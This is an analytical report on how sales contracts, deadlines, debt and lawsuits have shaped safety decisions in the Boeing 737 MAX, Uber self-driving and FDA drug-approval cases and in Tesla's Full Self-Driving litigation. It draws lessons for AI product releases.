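The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a sales promise affecting safety decisions. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

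In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to Boeing's 737. Boeing thought it did not have time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737 and called the new version the MAX. Airlines that already flew the 737 would save a lot of money if their pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Boeing told them that a short course taken on a computer would be enough, before the FAA decided in August 2016 what training pilots would need.

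Boeing put the promise into a contract with Southwest Airlines in December 2011. It agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if, for any reason, the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than 10 hours of any training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours. The committee estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the $1 million payments would total about $280 million.

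This clause made simulator training for pilots very expensive for Boeing, which gave the company a strong reason to persuade the FAA that pilots did not need it. The clause did not penalize late delivery, so it gave Boeing little reason to hurry. Another year of work would have saved Boeing the money only if it made the two models more alike.

### How the promise affected the flight software

The MAX's engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, which could push the nose up when it was already pointing steeply upward. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilot and relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

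Boeing had evidence of this danger as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly noted the test in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

Boeing's staff also saw MCAS as a threat to the training goal.

| Date | Event |
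|---|---|
| May 2013 | The chief project engineer lists pilot training among 14 open issues, and names a change caused by MCAS as one of the concerns |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact" |
| July 2014 | Boeing announces that pilots of the older model will not need a simulator course |
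| March 30, 2016, morning | Program leaders approve a redesign that lets MCAS activate at lower speeds |
| The same day, about three hours later | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, and an official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
| August 2016 | The FAA provisionally decides that pilots do not need simulator training |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the agency.

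The emails are good evidence that the training goal affected what Boeing told regulators and pilots, but weaker evidence that it affected the design of MCAS. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design. It may have done so because it expected pilots to react quickly, rather than because a second sensor would have meant more training. The committee connects the training goal more directly to another design decision. It found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates speed from other data when the usual sensors may be wrong, partly because the indicator might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

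### How much the contract mattered

The two most senior managers of the MAX program said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. They also defended the training goal on safety grounds, arguing that a pilot who may fly both models on the same day should not have to keep remembering which one it is. Their argument supports making the two aircraft behave alike, but it is a weak reason to leave a system that behaves differently out of the manual.

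Boeing would probably have tried to avoid simulator training even without the money at stake in the Southwest clause, since it was making the same promise to other airlines. In February 2015 Forkner warned his superiors that stricter training would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers, because there were too few simulators. In a December 2017 message he boasted that talking airlines out of simulator training had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

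The release model helps show how bad the bargain was. The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion. If Boeing had expected a loss of that size, avoiding simulator training to save $400 million would have been worthwhile only if the training cut the chance of such a disaster by less than 2 percentage points. Boeing's managers probably believed the training would reduce the risk by much less than that, because they assumed pilots would recognize the problem within seconds. They may never have knowingly traded safety for money. But the company had a commercial reason to keep this assumption about pilots, and did so despite its own simulator test.

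Waiting customers can also put pressure on a regulator, as a dispute over another Boeing aircraft, the 787, showed. Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that helped protect the fuel in the wings from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's specialists rejected the change in February 2019, but their managers overruled them a week later. One FAA official told the committee's staff that building the wings before approval was a way of gaming the system, because Boeing could then point to its delivery schedule and the millions of dollars it would lose by scrapping them. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before it had approval. An AI company could put similar pressure on its own safety reviewers by letting customers plan around a feature before the reviewers had finished testing it.

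### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

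| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the system takes her for a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignores her earlier movements after each switch |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes an emergency but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
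| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, with the car traveling at 39 miles an hour |

Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed the sensors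 worked perfectly.

By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes, so both systems could run together. The conflict was a real engineering problem, but Uber solved it within nine months. It could probably have solved it before the crash if it had been willing to test later or more slowly.

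The operator, who should have been the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber had reason to know that operators used their phones. Its managers rarely checked recordings from the in-car cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

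### Reports of deadline pressure at Uber

The evidence of a deadline comes from journalists; none of the NTSB's findings concerns a launch date. *The New York Times* reported five days after the crash that the unit was aiming to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Its managers in Arizona were also preparing to give Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride that April. According to the newspaper, the cars were struggling to drive an average of 13 miles before a human had to intervene.

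If these reports are right, the demonstration could help explain the braking rules. A passenger on a short ride notices needless hard braking immediately, but is very unlikely to experience an emergency in which the car fails to brake. But false alarms are a safety problem too, because a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Uber might have limited the braking for this reason even without a deadline.

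The smaller crew also has two possible explanations. It meant Uber could run more cars and collect more test miles before a launch, but it also meant fewer employees per mile, which saves money whether or not there is a deadline. To tell these motives apart, an investigator would need the internal messages in which managers proposed the change.

No customer had paid for the driverless service in advance. Uber had given passengers free rides in its test cars, but stopped in November 2017. The crash may be evidence that a launch date can reduce safety, but it provides little evidence about the effect of customers paying in advance.

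### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help fund its reviews of new drugs. In return, the agency aims to decide on most applications by set dates. The fees are a kind of advance payment for a decision, not an approval, so the FDA can meet its deadline by turning the drug down.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with similar drugs it approved at other times. In the original paper, the drugs approved just before the deadline did worse on three measures.

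| Problem after approval | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The drug leaves the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| The drug gets a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker discontinues at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Suppose 2 percent of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn for safety reasons (an invented figure). An odds ratio of 5.5 would then mean that about 10 percent of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. But few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 2.6 percent to 36 percent. The study is therefore much better evidence that an effect exists than that it is large.

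The FDA disagreed with the study and immediately prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's trade-press report *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* Agency staff then challenged the analysis in a letter to the same medical journal. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined a detailed set of FDA approvals and again found that decisions clustered before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. This second study adds some support, but it is not fully independent because Carpenter led both.

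Difficult cases could also explain the pattern. Reviewers approve clearly safe drugs early and debate doubtful ones until the deadline, so drugs approved just before it might cause more problems even if nobody rushed. Comparing them with drugs approved shortly after their deadlines would test this. Those later cases should be at least as difficult, so if difficulty fully explains the pattern, they should have at least as many problems.

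A study of less formal deadlines partly avoids this difficulty. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of the approvals, more than twice the 8.3 percent that an even spread would give. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before each country's main holidays. According to NBER's summary, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

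Cohen and colleagues think that officials hurry to finish pending work. A holiday has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is, so difficult cases are a less likely explanation for the pattern. Companies could still be timing their applications so that certain drugs come up for approval in December, or officials could be leaving the doubtful ones until then. The number of reported side effects also depends on how many people take a drug, so a popular drug can look more dangerous than a rarely used one.

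These informal deadlines were the regulators' own, and no drug company owed anyone money if an official missed one. If the explanation is right, people may check a product less carefully before a deadline simply because they want to finish their work. This could also happen at AI companies, even if the staff who run safety tests have no personal stake in the revenue from a launch.

### Earnings forecasts and debt

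Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and managers try hard not to miss them. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that rates of injury and illness were roughly 5 to 15 percent higher at US workplaces whose parent companies met or just beat the forecast than at those whose parent companies missed it or beat it comfortably. The companies that met or just beat the forecast also gave their employees more work and cut spending that was easy to postpone.

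Companies that beat the forecast comfortably did not have many injuries. They should have if a sudden rise in orders explained both the injuries and the earnings, since busy workers have more accidents and a busy company earns more. This makes it more likely that some managers reached the target by spending less on safety or asking too much of their staff.

The difference was smaller where unions had a stronger presence and where a company's insurance premiums rose more after injuries. This fits the release model, in which a company that bears more of the harm accepts less risk.

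Companies also make promises to their lenders. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that companies with more debt had more product recalls, and more serious ones. A company that must pay its lenders this year may save money on parts or inspections, because the resulting faults may not appear until later.

Poor management is the obvious alternative explanation, since a badly run company may both borrow too much and make bad products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because companies often decide when to announce them and may delay when short of cash. If indebted companies delay recalls more than others, the true difference in safety could be larger than the difference in recalls.

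### What carries over to AI

The evidence about deadlines and financial promises applies to AI companies better than the evidence about customers' money does.

| Evidence | Source of the pressure | Had customers paid for a missing ability? | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | A penalty if pilots could not switch freely between models | Airlines had ordered a future aircraft, but the penalty mattered more than any deposits | A contract that promises an AI system will need little human supervision |
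| Uber's test cars | A reported demonstration and launch date | No | A robotaxi service with an announced opening date |
| Drug approvals | Formal and informal review deadlines | No, though companies paid for the review | Safety testers who must finish before a launch |
| Workplace injuries | Analysts' profit forecasts | No | A release that lets a company report deferred revenue in a weak quarter |
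| Product recalls | Payments to lenders | No | An AI lab with large bills and little cash |

The evidence on deadlines is the closest match to AI releases. Testers who get one week from an AI lab are in much the same position as an FDA official with a stack of applications in late December. The main difference is that the FDA does not sell the drugs it reviews, while many AI companies decide whether their own products have passed. Deadlines could therefore have a stronger effect at those companies.

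The Boeing clause is a warning that promises can affect safety even when they seem to have little to do with it. A company might tell a hospital that its AI can read scans without a doctor checking each one, and offer a discount if this turns out to be wrong. If testing then showed that a doctor was needed, the company would lose money by admitting it. Tesla faces a similar problem with the Cybercab, because a supervising driver couldn't take over in a car without a steering wheel.

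The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI. A 10 percent rise in workplace injuries, for example, cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot or a driverless car will fail. AI companies can also correct many faults by over-the-air update, while Boeing had to wait for the FAA to let the MAX fly again. An update can end a danger sooner, but a company that knows it can fix faults later may be tempted to release too early.

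Accident investigations are a biased sample too. Congress examined Boeing's contract because 346 people had died. Other manufacturers may have agreed to similar clauses and then paid the penalty, or found a safe way to avoid it, without anyone outside the company hearing about it. The Boeing case is strong evidence that a sales promise can affect safety decisions, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

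The evidence is thinnest on how release decisions are affected when customers have already paid, as early buyers of Tesla's Full Self-Driving had. Boeing stood to lose money if it broke its promise, and a company in debt must keep paying its lenders. A company that has taken non-refundable payments without promising a delivery date faces neither of these financial pressures. The closest evidence is Mollick's work on crowdfunding, which covered delays but not safety.

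## Lawsuits by buyers and shareholders

Lawsuits can put pressure on a seller even when its contracts do not, because a court can order it to refund buyers' money that it expected to keep. Shareholders can sue over promises that raised the share price, and crash victims can sue over software that a company released too early or whose abilities it overstated. Tesla has faced all three kinds of suit, which create different incentives.

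### What a buyer can claim

Someone who paid for an ability that never arrived can bring several claims under US law, but each has a weak point in a case like FSD.

| Claim | What the buyer must show | Difficulty with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The seller promised the ability and did not provide it in time | The written offer had no date and depended on validation and approval |
| Breach of warranty | The product was unfit for use or did not match a guarantee | The car works normally with a person driving |
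| Fraud | The seller knew a statement was false, and the buyer relied on it | A sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The seller had no reasonable grounds for a statement | The claim suits statements of fact better than predictions |
| False advertising | The advertising would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important | Buyers may have seen different advertising, or none |

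When a contract has no delivery date, US courts usually give the seller a reasonable time to deliver. Ten years would clearly be too long for furniture, but a judge would have trouble deciding how long a company may take to deliver something it still has to invent.

The small sum each buyer paid is another obstacle to suing. Thomas LoSavio paid $3,000 for FSD, and a lawyer would charge far more than that to take Tesla to trial. In a class action, one person sues for everyone in the same position. Stempel (2025) points out in *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* that this can bring larger recoveries at lower cost. Sellers therefore have good reason to keep buyers from suing together.

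### The arbitration clause

In September 2022, several Tesla owners filed suits in California, and the court combined them into one case with five plaintiffs. Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) asked the court to send four of the plaintiffs to private arbitration. Those four had clicked a "Place Order" button below a link to Tesla's order agreement, which contained an arbitration clause.

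Tesla's arbitration clause says that a buyer with a complaint must write to the company and wait 60 days. A single arbitrator then decides the dispute, including any over "statements about our products". Tesla pays the arbitration fees. The buyer may go to small claims court instead, but buyers cannot combine their cases. They can opt out of the clause only by sending Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing.

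The four owners said the link was too easy to miss and the terms were unfair. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, noting that the link was blue and its type was the same size as the button's. On September 30, 2023, Judge Haywood Gilliam paused their part of the case while they went to arbitration, according to the docket entry in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*. LoSavio had sent the letter, so he could stay in court.

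The 30-day limit favors companies that sell AI abilities before they exist. Buyers must decide within that time whether to keep their right to sue, but they may not learn for years that the ability isn't coming.

Buyers willing to go to arbitration alone can still win. In 2025 Electrek reported that an arbitrator had ordered Tesla to refund about $10,000 to Marc Dobin, a lawyer who had bought Full Self-Driving in 2021. Dobin complained, among other things, that Tesla had made access depend on a Safety Score without telling him when he paid. The award sets no precedent for other buyers, but it shows how a claim for non-delivery can penalize a company for limiting a release on safety grounds. Tesla would have had a better defense if it had given the software to every buyer, including those with low Safety Scores.

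### The claims that survived

In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin, who had taken over the case, dismissed LoSavio's warranty claims. She found that he had not adequately shown the cars were unfit for use, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024).

Judge Lin let the fraud and negligence claims continue over two statements Tesla made in 2016. Tesla had said that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and that one would drive itself across the country within about a year. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024) notes that Lin did not rule on whether the claims were true. But if Tesla meant that the hardware was good enough for high or full automation, she wrote, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity" (Transport Topics' *Judge*).

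The hardware statement was a better basis for a lawsuit than the cross-country drive, which Musk had presented as a goal he felt "pretty good" about. The statement described equipment that the cars supposedly had on the day of the sale, so engineers can test whether it was true.

### Judge Lin's three classes

On August 18, 2025, Lin allowed LoSavio to represent two groups of California buyers who wanted money back. One group bought FSD between October 20, 2016, and May 19, 2017, before Tesla's arbitration terms applied. The other bought it between May 19, 2017, and July 31, 2024, and opted out of arbitration. She also approved a class that wanted a court order to stop Tesla from repeating the hardware claim until its cars could drive themselves.

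To sue together, the buyers had to show that nearly all of them had seen the same statement. In her *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Lin inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the FSD package would first have read Tesla's Autopilot web page, which carried the hardware statement for almost eight years. Her reasons were that Tesla sells its cars directly, does not advertise on television or in magazines, and usually described FSD in detail only on that page.

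She did not make the same inference about the cross-country drive. Musk had mentioned it only four times. Two of his posts drew about 300 and 2,300 reactions, and there was no evidence that the statement had ever been on Tesla's website.

Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019, only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Lin gave this little weight because most visitors to a carmaker's website are not buying self-driving software. The relevant figure was the share of FSD buyers who had read the page, which Tesla's data did not show. A survey of buyers might have shown it, but LoSavio's marketing expert had not yet surveyed anyone.

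Tesla had other defenses, which Lin also rejected at this stage:

- **Warnings:** Tesla said its website, manuals and contracts made clear that the system only assisted a driver. Lin replied that those documents described what the car could do now, and that a buyer could read them and still believe the hardware was ready for more.
- **Different computers:** Tesla said it had changed the hardware several times, so each version needed its own proof. LoSavio's engineering expert answered that all the versions shared some weaknesses, such as sensors that work poorly in bad weather.
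- **Late claims:** Tesla said many buyers had waited too long to sue. LoSavio bought in 2017 and says he discovered the alleged fraud in April 2022. Lin thought the buyers could argue this point together.

The two sides also disagreed about what FSD is worth. Under California law, a misled buyer can generally recover the price minus the value of what they received. LoSavio wanted the whole price back, arguing that Tesla had delivered nothing it could plausibly market as safe, reliable self-driving. This argument is difficult to make for people who use the supervised version every day.

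### Why the appeals court reversed

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let Tesla appeal before trial. Mealey's *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026) reports that the lower court paused the case on January 5. Tesla argued that LoSavio had not provided enough evidence that buyers saw the statement.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit* (2026). It pointed out that someone could walk into a Tesla store and order FSD without reading the web page. It did not want courts to assume that everyone had seen a statement unless the statement was impossible to avoid.

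On October 16, 2026, three appeals judges reversed Lin's decision on all three classes. They found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page. Lin had acknowledged this but thought it very likely that they had visited the page anyway. The appeals judges did not think that likelihood was enough.

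Lin's classes probably included some people who never read the statement and would have received money for a deception that did not affect them. The appeals court's approach, however, makes it easier for a company to avoid a class action by putting its boldest claim on an optional page. Ehsan expects suits to struggle when they rely on pages that buyers had to seek out, and to do better when they rely on material that every buyer saw. Every FSD buyer saw the words "Full Self-Driving" in the name of the package, but Lin had based the classes on the hardware statement.

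The appeals judges did not decide whether that statement was true. Their ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. LoSavio can continue his own claim before Lin and may propose a smaller class of people who can show they saw the page. Drivers have also asked the full Ninth Circuit to take up the question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

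Any new class will also need a solid method for calculating its losses. The law blog Inside Class Actions describes another 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that "merely gesturing" at a method is not enough.

The appeals court's ruling in October may have saved Tesla less money than the headlines suggested. Particle.news' *Tesla Faces Class-Action Backlash Over Long-Promised Self-Driving* puts the affected group at roughly 3,000 owners. If each had been refunded $8,000, Tesla would have owed $24 million, about 3 percent of its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. Refunding the same amount to each of the roughly 300,000 HW3 owners thought to have bought FSD would cost $2.4 billion. In the United States, Tesla's arbitration clause probably protects it from more of these claims than the ruling did.

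### Suits in other countries

Buyers elsewhere don't face quite the same obstacles. In China, ten owners have sued Tesla for more than 3.95 million yuan ($583,000), and a Beijing court had held the first hearing by June 2026. The owners say that regulators have not approved FSD and that Tesla hid hardware defects. Tesla replied that some functions work fully, some work partly and others are still in development (Claims Journal's *Tesla Facing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026)). The claims average about 395,000 yuan per owner, several times the 64,000 yuan that Tesla charged for FSD in China. Chinese consumer law lets a buyer who proves fraud claim three times the price on top of a refund, which makes a suit by only ten people worthwhile.

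In Australia, the law firm JGA Saddler brought a class action against Tesla in 2025 for people who had bought a Model 3 or Model Y since 2021. It alleges sudden unexplained braking, overstated battery range and hardware that cannot support self-driving. Australian courts do not require a judge to certify a class first, so Tesla cannot end the group case at the stage where it won in California. Australian law also treats a prediction as misleading unless the company produces some evidence that it had reasonable grounds for making it. This rule could matter a great deal in Tesla's case because the company has missed so many of the dates it predicted.

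The Dutch-based group of HW3 owners was still preparing its case when Tesla held its shareholder meeting in December 2026. Dutch law lets an organization sue for damages on behalf of many people, though those who live abroad generally have to sign up. Under EU rules on consumer sales, a product must match the seller's public statements about it, unless the seller shows that a statement could not have influenced the purchase. Tesla might therefore have to prove that the hardware claim made no difference to European buyers, whereas the California buyers had to prove that they had seen it.

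If these suits succeed, Tesla could owe far more abroad than it owed LoSavio's classes. The owners must still show that the cars lacked what Tesla promised. Musk's admissions about HW3 should help them.

### Shareholders and forecasts

A shareholder who sues for fraud must usually show that the company made a false or misleading statement, that it did so deliberately or with extreme recklessness, and that investors lost money as a result. Congress made this harder in 1995 by protecting forward-looking statements, such as forecasts of sales or launch dates. A company is generally not liable for a forecast if the forecast is labeled as one and comes with meaningful warnings, or if the shareholder cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

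The protection exists because investors benefit from hearing a company's plans, and executives would say little if every wrong forecast led to a lawsuit. It doesn't cover claims about what a product can do today.

Two Michigan pension funds sued over statements that Tesla and Musk made from 2019 to 2023. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on December 2, 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), because they had not adequately alleged either falsity or intent. The court did not rely on the special protection for forecasts.

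The judges read Musk's safety claims as comparing drivers who have the technology with drivers who don't, because Tesla had said the system needed "a fully attentive driver". They did not think that "capable of zero intervention drives" meant the car was already autonomous, since Musk had said he still had to intervene. They treated at least half of the eight statements about timing as opinions, and the funds had not shown that Musk disbelieved them.

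Tesla's warnings to investors that the technology might take longer also weakened the funds' case, as did the timing of Musk's share sales. He sold after the bad news had come out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter.

This ruling strongly protects people who sincerely believe their optimistic statements. The judges would not treat later failures as proof that an earlier statement was false, so even a long series of missed dates does little to help shareholders without evidence of what Musk knew when he gave each date. Internal test results could provide that evidence, but shareholders in a US securities case normally can't demand such records until the case survives a motion to dismiss.

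In August 2025 a shareholder, Denise Morand, sued Tesla in federal court in Austin, alleging that it had hidden the risk that its robotaxis would drive dangerously. Her case concerns the danger of an early release rather than a missed date. After the Austin launch that June, videos showed the cars speeding, entering a wrong lane and letting passengers out in the middle of the road. Tesla's shares fell by about 6 percent in two days, cutting its market value by roughly $68 billion. Morand still has to show that Tesla misled investors deliberately or recklessly. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind a court in Texas.

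### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and struck a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

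The jury considered whether Tesla had designed the system defectively and failed to warn drivers of its dangers. Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, but Tesla's marketing still mattered as evidence. The victims' lawyers argued that the name Autopilot and Musk's statements had led drivers to trust the system too much, and McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. This helped explain why he had looked away and why a warning in the manual might not have been enough.

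Tesla blamed McGee entirely. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The company also argued that the two sides had agreed to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount could still change.

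The verdict shows that promises about a future ability can increase what a company pays when an existing one fails. A jury may blame the company more for a distracted driver's mistake if the company encouraged the distraction. McGee was using driver assistance that Tesla had already delivered, so the verdict does not show that prepaid customers made Tesla release it too early.

### Which suits affect the release decision

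| Kind of suit | What it makes more expensive | Ways for the company to reduce the risk | Position in the US in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who never received the ability | Waiting | Deliver it, offer refunds, or require individual arbitration | Weak as a group, possible one by one |
| Buyers and shareholders misled by a statement | Bold claims | Add warnings, call forecasts opinions, or remove the claim | Weak, though Morand's case is different |
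| Crash victims | Unsafe releases and poor warnings | Improve the system, limit its use, warn drivers better, or settle | Strong after the Benavides verdict |

LoSavio's case falls partly under the first two rows, but its remaining legal claim concerns a false statement that the hardware was ready. Tesla could have avoided this claim by never making the statement, even if it had delivered nothing. Lin set the class period to end in August 2024, when Tesla removed the statement from its website, although the cars had not changed.

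The refund claim can still encourage a release, since late delivery would help Tesla's defense as it helped Apple's. But under LoSavio's argument, features that are not safe and reliable would not count as delivered. If courts accepted this argument, Tesla would gain little by releasing dangerous software to satisfy its buyers.

Lin also cited Tesla's failure to obtain California's permits for driverless testing as support for LoSavio's case. A company with a similar record may apply sooner to show a jury it tried. Applying sooner is better than releasing sooner, since a regulator can still refuse the application. But buyers' lawyers would treat a company that had waited for good safety reasons in much the same way, unless it could show those reasons from its test records.

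Lawsuits over a company's statements probably affect release decisions least. A company can usually protect itself by writing more carefully, and the pension funds' case shows how well that works. Such suits may even encourage an early release if executives believe they must meet an old forecast. Morand's case shows the risk of doing so with an unready product.

After the October ruling, crash suits are the strongest of the three kinds of suit in the United States. The $24 million that LoSavio's classes might have won is a tenth of what the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay for one crash. In the release model, this means that the extra cost of waiting (*c*) is low and the seller's own loss from a serious failure (*L*) is high.

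Suppose a bad release would lead to ten crashes that each cost Tesla $243 million, or $2.43 billion in all, and ignore the ordinary profit from releasing sooner. If waiting meant refunding $8,000 to each of 300,000 buyers, the formula implies that Tesla should release unless another quarter's work would cut the chance of those crashes by about 99 percentage points. If waiting meant refunding only 3,000 buyers, Tesla should wait for any reduction of more than 1 point. This example exaggerates the difference, since releasing dangerous software might not cancel the refunds. But it shows why a large, enforceable refund with a deadline could be dangerous, even though the buyers deserve their money.

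Crash suits have weaknesses too. More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and the managers who decide on a release may have left before the company pays any damages. Victims often settle in private, and Tesla won two California jury trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023. If a company expects to lose only one in ten such cases, at $243 million each, its expected loss per crash is about $24 million.

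The driver in the Key Largo crash was held two-thirds responsible. If the car had been a Cybercab, with no driver to share the blame, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in compensation. Crash suits therefore give Tesla a strong reason to be careful about removing the driver, but also a reason to keep calling a system supervised when many of its users have stopped watching the road.

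## Regulators' actions against false claims about AI

LoSavio's class action failed because the appeals judges doubted that nearly all the buyers had seen Tesla's claim about its hardware. A regulator does not usually have to prove this, and can act if a claim would mislead a reasonable person, regardless of who read it.

### The legal test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, set out its test for deception in 1983. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of consumers.

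A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing the claim. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken this rule even if the test supports the claim.

Regulators judge a forecast by what it implies about the present, because it can't be proved true or false when it is made. A company that says "Your car will drive itself next year" implies that it has good grounds to expect this. The forecast is misleading if the company's engineers have said the work will take five years. If they agreed with the date and were wrong, the company has probably done nothing unlawful, though each missed date makes the next forecast harder to justify.

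The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, asks whether a reasonable investor would have considered a false statement important. It has two advantages over the pension funds that sued Tesla. For some charges it only has to show carelessness, and the protection Congress gave forecasts in 1995 applies only to private suits.

### California's accusations against Tesla

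California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state. It began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021 and brought cases against both of the company's licenses. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which concerns the dealer license, lists four kinds of statement that Tesla made on its website between May 2021 and July 2022:

- the name "Autopilot"
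- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
- a sentence describing the system as "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat
- a description of a future journey, in which "all you will need to do is get in" and tell the car where to go

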